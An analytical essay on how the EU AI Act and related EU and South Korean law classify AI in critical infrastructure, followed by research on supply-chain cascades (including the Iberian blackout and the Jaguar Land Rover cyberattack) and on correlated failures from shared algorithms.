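The draft guidelines exclude software that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions. They also exclude assistants that predict consumption at transmission, regional or local level. The grid operator's program, which rates the reliability of a demand forecast, is therefore almost certainly not high-risk on the Commission's reading.

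A harder example in the Commission's draft is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, the differences between the electricity producers feed in and the electricity customers take out. The two must match closely at every moment, or the grid's frequency drifts from its normal 50 hertz. A human supervises the system, which makes forecasts for intervals of, say, 15 minutes. Network staff use the forecasts for planning, and the forecasts also influence companies that trade electricity.

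Suppose the system predicts a small surplus for the quarter-hour after six in the evening, when there will in fact be a shortage:

1. Power producers and traders expect low prices and hold back output.
2. The control room begins the quarter-hour short of power and has to use its reserves.
3. A large power station then fails for an unrelated reason, and the remaining reserves are too small to replace it.
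4. Automatic equipment disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid.

The Commission accepts most of this reasoning. It acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the network company, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still concludes that the system is not high-risk, because there is no direct link between the system and potential harm.

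Good arguments support that conclusion. Traders, a human supervisor, reserves and automatic protection all come between the forecast and a power cut. European rules on grid operation also require transmission operators to hold enough reserves to cover past imbalances at least 99 per cent of the time. The grid operator in the invented example could therefore cut only its reserves above that minimum, however high the confidence level of its program's forecast.

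But the Commission reasons differently about household gas appliances. In paragraph 43 of the section on products, it considers AI that makes combustion more efficient. Saving energy is not a safety function, yet the AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. The test for gas appliances is therefore what a failure could cause. For the grid, the Commission requires a protective function, even though a failure could cut off heating and medical equipment in many homes at once. A gas appliance may have fewer independent safeguards, which would justify different results but not different tests.

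### Nearly identical tools, opposite results

The uncertainty is greatest for anomaly detection, in which software looks for unusual patterns in data from the grid. The draft contains three examples:

| Use of the AI | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies while the grid is running, to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the critical functions it supports |
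| Detecting anomalies for a human operator to check, for example as a basis for future improvements | No | It only enriches decision-making |
| Predicting outages and warning the control centre, which can then switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act itself |

Timing does not fully separate the high-risk tools from the excluded ones. Software that helps an engineer decide whether to shut down a line now is more dangerous than software that helps plan next year's upgrades. But the excluded tools include one that warns the control centre about an imminent outage, and its warnings are as urgent as any in the first row.

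A person makes or checks the decision in all of the examples, so human involvement doesn't distinguish the high-risk ones either. It matters only for the exemption in Article 6(3), which McCann FitzGerald expect to be of little use here because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a narrow or preparatory task.

The Commission adds that a false prediction from the outage warning system creates no outage. That is true of false alarms, but a missed warning is more serious because an engineer who relies on the system may not switch loads in time. In the section on products, the Commission expressly counts false negatives as failures.

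These examples leave vendors some control over how their tools are classified. Because classification depends on the declared purpose, a vendor might write that its tool "enriches" decisions instead of supporting them, and sell much the same software. Operators, meanwhile, may encounter a broader interpretation. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an article from Bavaria's innovation agency, includes AI used to ensure load distribution and grid stability in the high-risk category.

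### A change in the law after the draft

The Commission published its draft in May, and the EU legislature amended the Act in July. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, keeps both parts of the definition of a safety component. It adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.

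Under a new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency and convenience is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system is a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". Both paragraphs apply throughout the Act, so AI in infrastructure is assessed by the consequences of its failure as well as by its purpose.

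This undermines paragraph 184 of the draft, which requires a system to perform one of the six protective functions. The Commission's web page on the AI Act also describes the infrastructure entry in terms of failure that could put citizens' life and health at risk. The final guidelines will probably have to allow for systems that are dangerous when they fail, even if nobody designed them for safety.

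The change might still not cover the imbalance forecast. "Would endanger" suggests a closer connection than "could", and a network company could argue that its reserves make danger unlikely. Article 6(1b) also mentions health and safety but not property, which the definition includes, so it is unclear whether the article would cover an optimisation tool that threatened a factory's machinery but nobody's health.

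### Proportionality and independent safeguards

The Commission has good reasons to keep the category small. Network companies use many programs to schedule repairs, handle customer requests and save energy, and most of these cannot hurt anyone. The legislature also warned, in recital 7 of the amending regulation, that the old definition risked extending high-risk status beyond what the danger justified. The law firm William Fry writes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission "has resisted pressure to read the high-risk perimeter expansively".

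BSA's point about security tools also applies to forecasting, since some operators might keep an older model if a better one required more paperwork. Engineers also design grids to withstand the loss of any single important component, which protects against that loss whether it comes from a storm, a broken cable or bad software.

This reasoning is weak because large failures usually have several causes. An inaccurate forecast, a missing reserve or a badly adjusted relay may each be harmless as long as everything else works. If regulators assess separately whether each part leads directly to harm, they may exclude every part of a combination that brings down the grid.

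### How the Iberian grid collapsed

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's (2026) summary of the final report, the blackout resulted from many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain.

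Reactive power is the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work for customers but affects the voltage. A generator that absorbs it holds the voltage down. The collapse unfolded roughly as follows:

1. In the half-hour before the blackout, power and voltage oscillated across the system. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but these measures also tended to raise the voltage.
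2. At about 12:32 the voltage climbed and generators in southern Spain began to disconnect.
3. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power. Without them the voltage climbed further, which caused more generators to disconnect.
4. The peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the European grid, and the lines to France opened. Automatic equipment cut off customers to restore the balance, but could not stop the collapse.

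ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the Iberian blackout the first in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

ENTSO-E does not name AI among the causes of the blackout. Digital Substation summarises the panel's conclusion as a failure of voltage management and "not a technology problem". The blackout is therefore strong evidence that an infrastructure failure can harm millions of people and companies, but it is not evidence that AI makes such failures more likely.

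The collapse does show why a test of direct harm is poorly suited to cascading failures. No single factor explains it. Some safeguards contributed, because equipment that disconnects a power station at high voltage protects the station but removes support from the grid. A Spanish government inquiry in June 2025 also criticised the grid operator's decision to schedule few conventional power stations to control voltage on the day of the collapse, and not to replace one that became unavailable the evening before. The operator disputed the criticism. There is no sign that AI made that decision, but a program that advised on it would resemble the planning and forecasting tools that the Commission excludes.

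Defenders of the filters can answer that the remedy for poor voltage control is to improve it. ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe the recommendations as ways to improve the security and coordination of the power system. Rules on the quality of forecasting software would not have stopped generators from disconnecting too readily.

### Duties that omit infrastructure

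An infrastructure system that counts as high-risk is still exempt from two duties that apply to systems in other parts of Annex III.

Article 27 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*) requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and set out what they will do if those risks materialise. The article excludes systems covered by point 2 of Annex III, as the law firm Freshfields also notes. A public water company would have to assess many high-risk hiring systems in this way, but not AI that controls the pressure in its pipes.

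Article 86, the right to an explanation, contains the same exception, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* shows. The exception often makes no difference, because many infrastructure systems make no decision about anyone in particular, but it matters when an operator has to choose between customers. If a power shortage forced a network company to disconnect some districts and high-risk AI selected them, neither a resident who depends on a breathing machine nor a factory could use Article 86 to find out why the system chose their district.

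Providers register most Annex III systems in an EU database that is largely open to the public, but they register infrastructure systems at national level. Secrecy can be justified, since a public list of the software that protects a grid would help attackers. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to check the number of systems that operators and vendors treat as high-risk.

### When a disruption counts as a serious incident

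Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Because it includes indirect harm, this definition is broader than the Commission's test for classifying a system as high-risk, which requires a direct link.

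The duty to report is much narrower, because Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems. If the imbalance forecast caused a blackout, its provider would not have to report the blackout under that article. AI authorities could therefore miss accidents that would show a system belongs in the high-risk category. A separate reporting duty covers general-purpose models.

Even for a high-risk system, the condition that a disruption be "irreversible" is hard to meet. The Iberian grid was running again within 16 hours, so on an ordinary reading its disruption was serious but not irreversible. Deaths or serious property damage during a blackout could still make it reportable. The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, instead of the usual 15.

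Article 73(9) narrows the duty again for providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate reports, but an authority that collects information about outages may not ask how the AI contributed.

Article 73 was not among the postponed rules, but it has no practical effect on infrastructure until the Annex III classification starts in December 2027. The 2026 amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and serious incidents involving those systems go to the AI Office. Infrastructure systems are an exception and generally remain with national authorities.

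### What resilience law adds

The CER Directive and NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important sectors, apply to infrastructure whether or not the AI Act classifies anything as high-risk. Both directives were adopted in 2022 and work through national laws, so details differ between countries.

| | CER Directive | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Operators that a member state has identified as critical | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, plus all critical entities |
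| Main duty | Assess all relevant natural and man-made risks, and plan for continuity | Manage risks to network and information systems, including backups and recovery |
| What to report | Events that significantly disrupt an essential service, or could do so | Events that compromise data or digital services and can cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
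| Detailed report | Within a month | Within a month of the fuller notice |

The CER Directive takes account of effects on economic activity and other sectors, and NIS2 expressly includes damage to "natural or legal persons". A factory's losses can therefore help make an incident reportable, although neither law gives the factory a right to compensation or an explanation.

The CER Directive would cover a blackout caused by a bad forecast, because its reporting duty applies whatever the cause. It is less clear that NIS2 would, because a model can make a poor prediction while running normally on correct data. In that case, nobody has compromised the data and the computer system is still available. The event would fall within NIS2 much more easily if a hacker had altered the weather data and caused the same wrong prediction.

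Neither directive sets a standard for the quality of automated decisions. A careful operator would include the failure of its forecasting model in a CER risk assessment, and an inspector could ask about it. But an operator with an excellent emergency plan could comply while using a mediocre model, because it does not have to measure the model's errors in cold weather, check whether the training data includes a severe winter, or record why it trusted a particular forecast.

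That may be a reasonable division of labour. An emergency plan works against failures that no one foresaw, and a hospital needs a working generator more than an accurate demand forecast. Bayern Innovativ presents the AI Act as adding AI-specific requirements to resilience and energy law without replacing either. But the Act adds almost nothing specific to forecasting that falls outside the high-risk category, and the operator may discover the model's weakness only when supply fails.

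Digital networks have a further complication. The CER Directive's main duties do not apply to operators in digital infrastructure, even if a member state has identified them as critical, because EU lawmakers left that sector to NIS2. A cloud provider must therefore protect its systems and report significant incidents under cybersecurity law. (Outages at a supplier that many organisations share raise problems of their own.)

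NIS2 also covers the manufacture of vehicles and their parts, and the car parts supplier, with 60 employees, is normally large enough to fall within it. The supplier may have to manage its own cyber risks and report incidents. Its customer must consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and the quality of its security practices. A manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers might well automate that assessment, so NIS2 could increase the number of companies scored by AI without giving them a way to challenge their scores.

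### South Korea's broader categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats infrastructure more simply. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that are used in listed areas and may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The areas include energy supply, drinking water production, transport, and the safe operation of nuclear facilities. The statute doesn't require the system to be a safety component, and its text doesn't require the government to have designated the operator as critical.

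The grid forecast would have a better chance of qualifying in South Korea, because the connection to human life and safety does not have to be direct. But guidance from the science ministry also considers how far humans take part in the final decision, so the forecast might still not qualify if an engineer reviews it. South Korea expressly includes nuclear facilities, whereas the EU entry leaves out most nuclear systems. South Korea does not have a separate category for digital infrastructure.

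Operators of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, arrange human supervision, keep records of their safety measures and, as far as technically possible, explain the main criteria behind the results. They need only try to assess the effects on fundamental rights. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A power company that only uses purchased software for its own planning might count as a user, in which case the vendor would have the duties instead.

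The maximum administrative fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The Act also does little for companies that AI systems assess. Its category for evaluations such as hiring and loan screening concerns effects on individuals' rights and duties, so a Korean manufacturer that used AI to drop a parts supplier would probably have no more duty to explain the decision than a European one.

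## How the failure of one firm spreads through a supply chain

A company's loss falls mostly on the company itself if its customers can quickly buy elsewhere and its suppliers can sell elsewhere. If they cannot, firms that had no part in the original decision lose production too. At worst, one organisation's failure causes others to fail in turn, which is called a cascade. The case for limiting AI regulation to decisions about individuals weakens the more often losses spread in this way.

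### Missing parts and lost orders

When a firm stops working, its customers downstream lose an input and its suppliers upstream lose orders. The damage can also spread to its customers' other suppliers, because a factory that stops for lack of one part no longer needs the rest.

The damage to a customer depends mostly on whether the failed firm's product is essential and how soon the customer can replace it. A tyre maker cannot work without rubber, but it can manage for some time without consultants. Stored supplies give a customer a few days or weeks to find another source. That source must have spare capacity, and the customer may have to test the new part before using it.

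Suppose the supplier with 60 employees makes latches, and losing the car manufacturer's contract forces it to close. Its one remaining customer was a seat maker, which sells all its seats to a bus builder. The supplier bought half the output of a small steel firm. The table shows each firm's weekly sales before the closure and the weekly sales it loses afterwards.

| Firm | Sales before | Loss if another firm sells the same latch | Loss if nobody else makes it |
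|---|---|---|---|
| Steel firm | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Supplier | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Seat maker | €600,000 | None | €600,000 |
| Bus builder | €2,000,000 | None | €2,000,000 |
| Total | €2,900,000 | €250,000 | €2,850,000 |

The upstream loss is the same in both cases, but the total is more than 11 times as large when nobody else makes the latch. With a replaceable latch, the economy as a whole may lose almost nothing, since a rival gains the supplier's orders and needs steel to fill them. (Adding up sales overstates the damage in both cases, because the price of a bus already includes the seat and the latch.)

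Manufacturers can eventually replace most parts. If the seat maker has a two-week stock of latches and needs six weeks to approve a substitute, seat and bus production stops for four weeks. The supplier's failure then costs the two firms €10.4 million in sales, although the supplier would have sold only €800,000 of latches in that time.

### Evidence from natural disasters

It is hard to measure how one firm's failure affects others in its supply chain because trading partners tend to have bad years together. When a supplier and its customer both lose sales in a recession, neither necessarily caused the other's loss. Natural disasters help economists separate losses passed between firms from losses with a shared cause, since a hurricane can close a supplier without damaging a customer a thousand miles away.

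*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examines 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could link suppliers to 2,051 customers. They left out pairs with headquarters less than 300 miles apart and checked whether the disaster had also hit the customer's own sites.

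After a disaster hit one of its suppliers, a customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10 per cent. This is a large effect given that these suppliers provided only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' inputs by cost. Sales did not rise above trend later, so they were apparently lost rather than postponed. The effect also disappeared if the two firms were not trading at the time, which makes a shared fall in demand an unlikely explanation. For every dollar of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40.

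The effect on customers depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat classed a supplier as hard to replace if it made differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. When a disaster hit one of these suppliers, its customers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the measure. For other suppliers, the effect was generally too small to distinguish from zero. Other firms that sold to the same customer also lost sales, but only if the supplier hit by the disaster was hard to replace.

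The main sample contains only listed companies, so a private firm with 60 employees would not appear in it. Japanese data cover such firms much better. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a credit reporting agency to study the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The records covered about half of all Japanese firms and almost all those with more than five employees. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of national output, so most of the firms in the data were outside the disaster area.

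The economists compared firms by their distance from the disaster along the supply chain:

| Position in the supply chain | Fall in sales growth |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms in the disaster area | 3.8 points |
| Those customers' own customers | 2.8 points |
| Suppliers of firms in the disaster area | 3.1 points |
| Those suppliers' own suppliers | 2.1 points |

The effect weakened with distance along the supply chain but reached beyond direct trading partners. Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They calculated that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without the trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. The links therefore more than doubled the estimated national loss, though this result depends on the model as well as the data.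 Other economists have attributed Japan's long industrial slump after the earthquake to lost energy output, which Carvalho and colleagues regard as a complementary explanation.

The downstream effect was less clear in an earlier version, *Supply Chain Disruptions*, where Carvalho, Nirei and Saito found it to be negative but statistically insignificant for firms with suppliers in the affected areas. It became significant when they looked only at suppliers that had gone out of business, which is closer to the case of the latch maker. They also found evidence of adaptation, since firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading relationships.

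The American and Japanese studies both measure lost sales. A firm whose growth falls by three percentage points has been harmed, but it has usually survived. The studies are therefore good evidence that damage spreads, but much weaker evidence of cascades in the strict sense, where one firm's failure causes others to fail.

### How much output depends on one firm

Disasters strike many firms at once, so their effects don't show what would happen if one particular company closed. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) simulated the closure of each company in a network of 91,595 Hungarian firms. They reconstructed the network for 2017 from value added tax records, which show who sells to whom and for how much.

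Their economic systemic risk index is the share of the network's total output that would be lost if one firm stopped and nobody replaced its supply or its demand. For a firm *j*, the formula is:

ESRI(*j*) = the sum, over all firms *i*, of (*s*(*i*) ÷ *S*) × (1 − *h*(*i*))

Here *s*(*i*) is firm *i*'s normal sales, *S* is the total for all firms, and *h*(*i*) is the fraction of its normal output that firm *i* can still produce after firm *j* stops. If the four firms in the invented example were a whole economy, the latch maker's index would be 0.98 when no other firm makes the latch and about 0.09 when another firm does.

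The simulation has four steps:

1. Start from the recorded network, with every firm at full production.
2. Set one firm's purchases and sales to zero.
3. Reduce each customer's output according to the inputs it still receives, and each supplier's output according to the orders it still has. Repeat this along the chain until the changes become negligible.
4. Give each firm the lower of two values, what it can still make and what it can still sell, and add up the losses.

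A shortage of an essential input reduces production in proportion, so a factory that receives half its usual steel makes half its usual output. Losing a non-essential input reduces production only partially. In the researchers' small example, a firm that loses an essential supplier stops production completely, while one that loses a non-essential supplier produces a third less.

The risk was extremely concentrated. Thirty-two firms, or 0.035 per cent of the total, each had an index of about 0.23, meaning that the failure of any one would affect roughly 23 per cent of national output. In their 2021 preprint, Diem and colleagues report that these firms account for 45 per cent of all firms' combined risk, and the top 100 for 74 per cent.

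About two thirds of the 32 companies form a core of manufacturers, energy companies and similar firms that depend on one another so heavily that the failure of one stops the rest. The others supply that core, and many of them are small. The failure of such a supplier endangers the economy only because its customers have no second source. The small latch maker could in principle be in this position, and no one could tell from its turnover or its 60 employees.

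### Substitution and the limits of tax data

The 23 per cent figure depends heavily on which inputs a firm is assumed to need. Diem and colleagues treated physical goods as essential to firms that make physical goods, and services as non-essential. The highest values rose to about 42 per cent when they treated every input as essential for every firm, and the group of extremely risky firms disappeared when they treated every input as non-essential. Nobody has surveyed the firms to find out which assumption fits each of them.

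The researchers also had to estimate how easily customers could replace a failed supplier. They used market share, treating a firm with a small share of its industry's output as easy to replace. This is reasonable for flour or gravel, but it may understate the risk from a small company that makes a part nobody else makes, because the tax records give an industry code but don't describe the product.

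Other simplifications bias the result in different directions. The calculation exaggerates the loss from a long stoppage because it holds the network fixed, so no competitor expands and no customer redesigns its product. It also understates the loss by ignoring the damage to suppliers of complementary parts. Leaving out imports and exports is a serious omission for a small open economy such as Hungary. Carvalho and colleagues estimated from the Japanese data that inputs from different firms were weak substitutes, so over a year the truth probably lies between the extremes that the Hungarian team tested.

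Changing which firms supply which customers could make a supply network less fragile. In *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2026) simulated such changes in six parts of the supply networks of Ecuador and Hungary, each with about 1,000 firms. A computer repeatedly picked two similar supply links and swapped the suppliers, so that each customer bought the same kinds of input from a different firm. It kept the swaps that lowered the average risk index and rejected most of the others. The average risk fell by 16 to 50 per cent, with almost no change in what firms produced.

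About 55 per cent of supply relationships disappear within a year, according to evidence that Zelbi and colleagues cite. Ending one is therefore ordinary, and most such endings cannot cause serious disruption. When the computer accepted every supplier swap regardless of its effect, the average risk stayed close to the observed level. Switching suppliers more or less at random therefore seems to make the network neither safer nor more fragile, although an individual firm may still become more or less critical.

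The study shows that safer networks are possible, but not that firms could reach them cheaply, because it leaves out the cost of switching and any incentive to switch. Its data are also incomplete. According to the 2025 preprint, Hungarian firms in 2017 had to report only invoices with more than 1 million forints of tax, then about $3,500. For this study, the researchers could see which Hungarian firms traded with each other but not how much, so they couldn't tell a supplier of trivial quantities from a main supplier.

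### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

The cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) at the end of August 2025 shows the upstream effect on a large scale. The company's first *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) says it shut down its own systems to limit the damage, which severely disrupted production and sales. Its UK factories stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September.

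The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent group that grades cyber incidents by their cost, estimated that the JLR incident cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). On this estimate, it was probably the most expensive cyber incident the country had experienced. The Centre also estimated that it affected more than 5,000 UK organisations, including car dealers and suppliers at several levels. Suppliers had orders cancelled or delayed and did not know how much JLR would buy later.

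The Independent reported in *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025) that JLR bore more than half of the cost. The other organisations therefore shared less than £950 million, or under £190,000 each on average. A loss of that size may be a temporary setback for a large dealer, but it could bankrupt a small parts maker with one main customer. The average does not show how the losses were distributed, and a firm counted as "affected" did not necessarily close. The figures come from a model that the Cyber Monitoring Centre describes as sensitive to its assumptions, particularly about how quickly production would recover.

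Suppliers lost orders and also waited for payment, because the shutdown had disrupted invoicing. In late September, JLR was still working through the backlog of payments to them. A supplier waiting to be paid has delivered its parts and paid its staff but has no money coming in. The government responded with a £1.5 billion loan guarantee, which National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* describes as support for the supplier base and its cash flow. According to Lecourrier.vn's *Un an après la cyberattaque* (2026), JLR's head of operations told the news agency AFP a year after the attack that the company had recovered very well, but that statement does not show whether its suppliers had.

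### From disasters to automated decisions

None of these shocks was an AI decision. Earthquakes and storms caused the losses in the two disaster studies, the Hungarian failures were simulated, and JLR suffered a ransomware attack in which investigators now see Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). The evidence establishes that harm to one company can reach many others, but not that automated scoring causes such harm or causes it more often than human judgement does.

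Some inference is still possible, because a customer that runs out of latches has the same problem whatever the reason the latch maker closed. In a summary for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat wrote that their results could "plausibly be extended" to other shocks to a single firm, such as strikes or a change of management. A wrongly refused loan that closes a supplier would be another such shock.

A decision to drop a supplier differs from a hurricane in one important respect, however. The car manufacturer chooses the moment and can arrange another source first, so its own production need not stop. If its program recommends dropping the only firm that makes a vital part, the manufacturer will suffer for the mistake itself and has every reason to reverse it. The danger is greater for the supplier's other customers, who had no say. For them to lose production because of a wrong score, several things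 have to happen:

- The lost contract is large enough to close the supplier or make it cut output.
- The supplier cannot find new customers or borrow enough to survive until it does.
- Its remaining customers need what it makes and run out before they can replace it.

Each condition is realistic, but all three together are much less common than a wrong score.

Refusing a firm credit can do damage faster. A supplier with a full order book may still have to close if it cannot pay for steel and wages while it waits for customers to pay, which is why the payment backlog at JLR was so serious. A company that closes may also leave its lenders with losses. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* (Poledna, Hinteregger and Thurner, 2018) maps the debts between 50,159 Austrian firms and banks to assess how important individual companies are to the financial system.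 One bank's mistaken refusal matters little if another bank will lend, so the outcome depends partly on whether lenders use similar models and make the same mistake. Shared mistakes of this kind are correlated failures, a separate problem from one failure causing another.

The scoring program also has no information about the supplier's other customers. It predicts whether the supplier will deliver to the manufacturer, and its score does not include the harm to a bus builder two steps away. A purchasing manager would probably not know about the bus builder either, so in this respect AI does not add to an old problem. Diem and colleagues note that most companies do not know the dependencies beyond their direct partners.

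### Why most failures do little damage

The same research also provides the best evidence for a narrow rule. In the Hungarian simulation, 99.8 per cent of firms each affect less than 1 per cent of the economy, and only 165 affect more. The median firm's failure would reduce national output by about two millionths. In the American data, losing an easily replaced supplier had little measurable effect on customers. If the law imposed high-risk duties on every AI system that scores a company, nearly all of the effort would go into decisions about firms whose closure would barely affect the wider economy.

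The harm can still spread beyond the failed firm. The average Hungarian index is 0.018 per cent, so the values for all 91,595 firms add up to about 16.5 times the network's total output. Without the 100 riskiest firms, the rest still add up to more than four times that output. In the simulation, then, if each of these remaining firms failed separately, the combined losses would be at least four times what the firms themselves produce. Most of that loss falls on other firms. It is usually too small and scattered to appear in national statistics, so it matters little to the national economy, but it matters to a seat maker that loses a month's production.

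The remedies that Diem and colleagues propose are also a reason for restraint in AI law. They suggest second suppliers for critical parts, compulsory stockpiles at the riskiest companies, and official monitoring of the few firms that matter most. Like the resilience duties for infrastructure, these measures would work whatever caused the disruption, whereas better testing of scoring software would not have helped JLR's suppliers.

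A rule could instead cover only decisions about the firms on which many others depend. Size would be a poor way to identify them, because some of the 32 riskiest Hungarian companies are small. The group also changes quickly. Twelve of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were no longer in the group a year later. A vendor of scoring software would not know which of the scored companies were in it, and the companies probably would not know either.

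## Whether shared AI systems make many organisations fail together

A cascade needs trading links, because a firm has to lose a supplier or a customer before the damage reaches it. Correlated failure can happen without those links, since ten firms that never trade with one another can all fail on the same morning if they rely on the same software. AI could increase this risk, because a bad purchasing program may misjudge the suppliers of every company that buys it, whereas a purchasing manager's bad judgement affects only one company's suppliers.

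*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models in the same way because their developers used similar data or designs. Organisations can also fail together because their automated systems react to one another, or because a technology supplier they all depend on breaks down.

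### One supplier and ten possible buyers

Suppose the parts supplier with 60 employees is a sound company and offers its products to ten manufacturers, each using a program that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound companies. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the supplier is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program on the same data, they all get the same answer, so the chance is 10 per cent.

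| Out of 1,000 sound suppliers | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suppliers that at least one buyer rejects | About 651 | 100 |
| Suppliers that all ten buyers reject | Practically none | 100 |

Sharing a program concentrates the same number of mistakes on 100 companies and spares another 551 that would otherwise have had at least one wrong rejection. This is worse only if ten rejections do more than ten times the damage of one. They probably do for a small company, which can survive one lost contract by finding another customer, but not if every potential customer makes the same error.

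Most real markets lie between the two columns, and a modest overlap between the programs' decisions is enough to make a negligible risk serious. If the ten programs produce the same result for 30 per cent of the 1,000 companies and assess the rest independently, all ten still reject about 30 companies.

Organisations that share a program make identical errors only if they also give it identical inputs. Manufacturers that run the same program on their own delivery records may score the same supplier differently. But ten different programs would all make the same mistake if they read the same wrong entry in a credit agency's file, and so would ten human managers. Shared data caused correlated rejections long before AI. A shared program adds to the problem mainly when it replaces judgements that used to be separate.

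### When a more accurate program makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a program more accurate than human judgement can leave the companies that use it worse off. In their model, two firms each want to hire one candidate. Each can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate ranking program that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the program, they have the same list, so the firm that chooses second gets the second name on it.

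The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then less likely to have taken the best candidate.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate program that each firm will prefer to use, regardless of what its rival does, even though both firms would be better off if neither used it.

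In an invented example, two manufacturers each need one of three suppliers, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either of them. The human buyer and the program both rank the suppliers according to the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. Each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the human buyer and 2.2 for the program. The human buyer therefore puts the best supplier first 57 per cent of the time and the program 60 per cent. The table shows the average value one manufacturer obtains.

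| | Rival uses a human buyer | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer uses a human buyer | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Manufacturer uses the program | 2.282 | 2.239 |

The program is the better choice in both columns. But when both manufacturers use it, each obtains 2.239, compared with 2.241 when both use human buyers. Neither manufacturer ends up with the best supplier in 12.4 per cent of cases, up from 11.6 per cent with human buyers, because nobody separately assesses a supplier that the program has misjudged.

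The loss in this example is only about 0.1 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example where the loss is roughly 4 per cent, with three candidates and a different kind of ranking error. They can also construct cases where the total value of the hires becomes negative, if bad employees cost more than they produce.

Sharing a program often causes no loss. If the program is much more accurate than people, its accuracy outweighs the missing second opinion. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using a separate, equally accurate one.

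The 2021 paper, co-written by Jon Kleinberg, left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that firms acting in their own interest always obtain at least half of the best achievable total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are, a result it calls "rather reassuring". The guarantee assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It weakens as rankings break the second assumption, as a program might if it consistently underrated good suppliers from one region, and disappears if the violations are severe enough. Even when it holds, the guarantee allows a loss of nearly half, which would be very large, although nobody has shown that real markets come close to this worst case.

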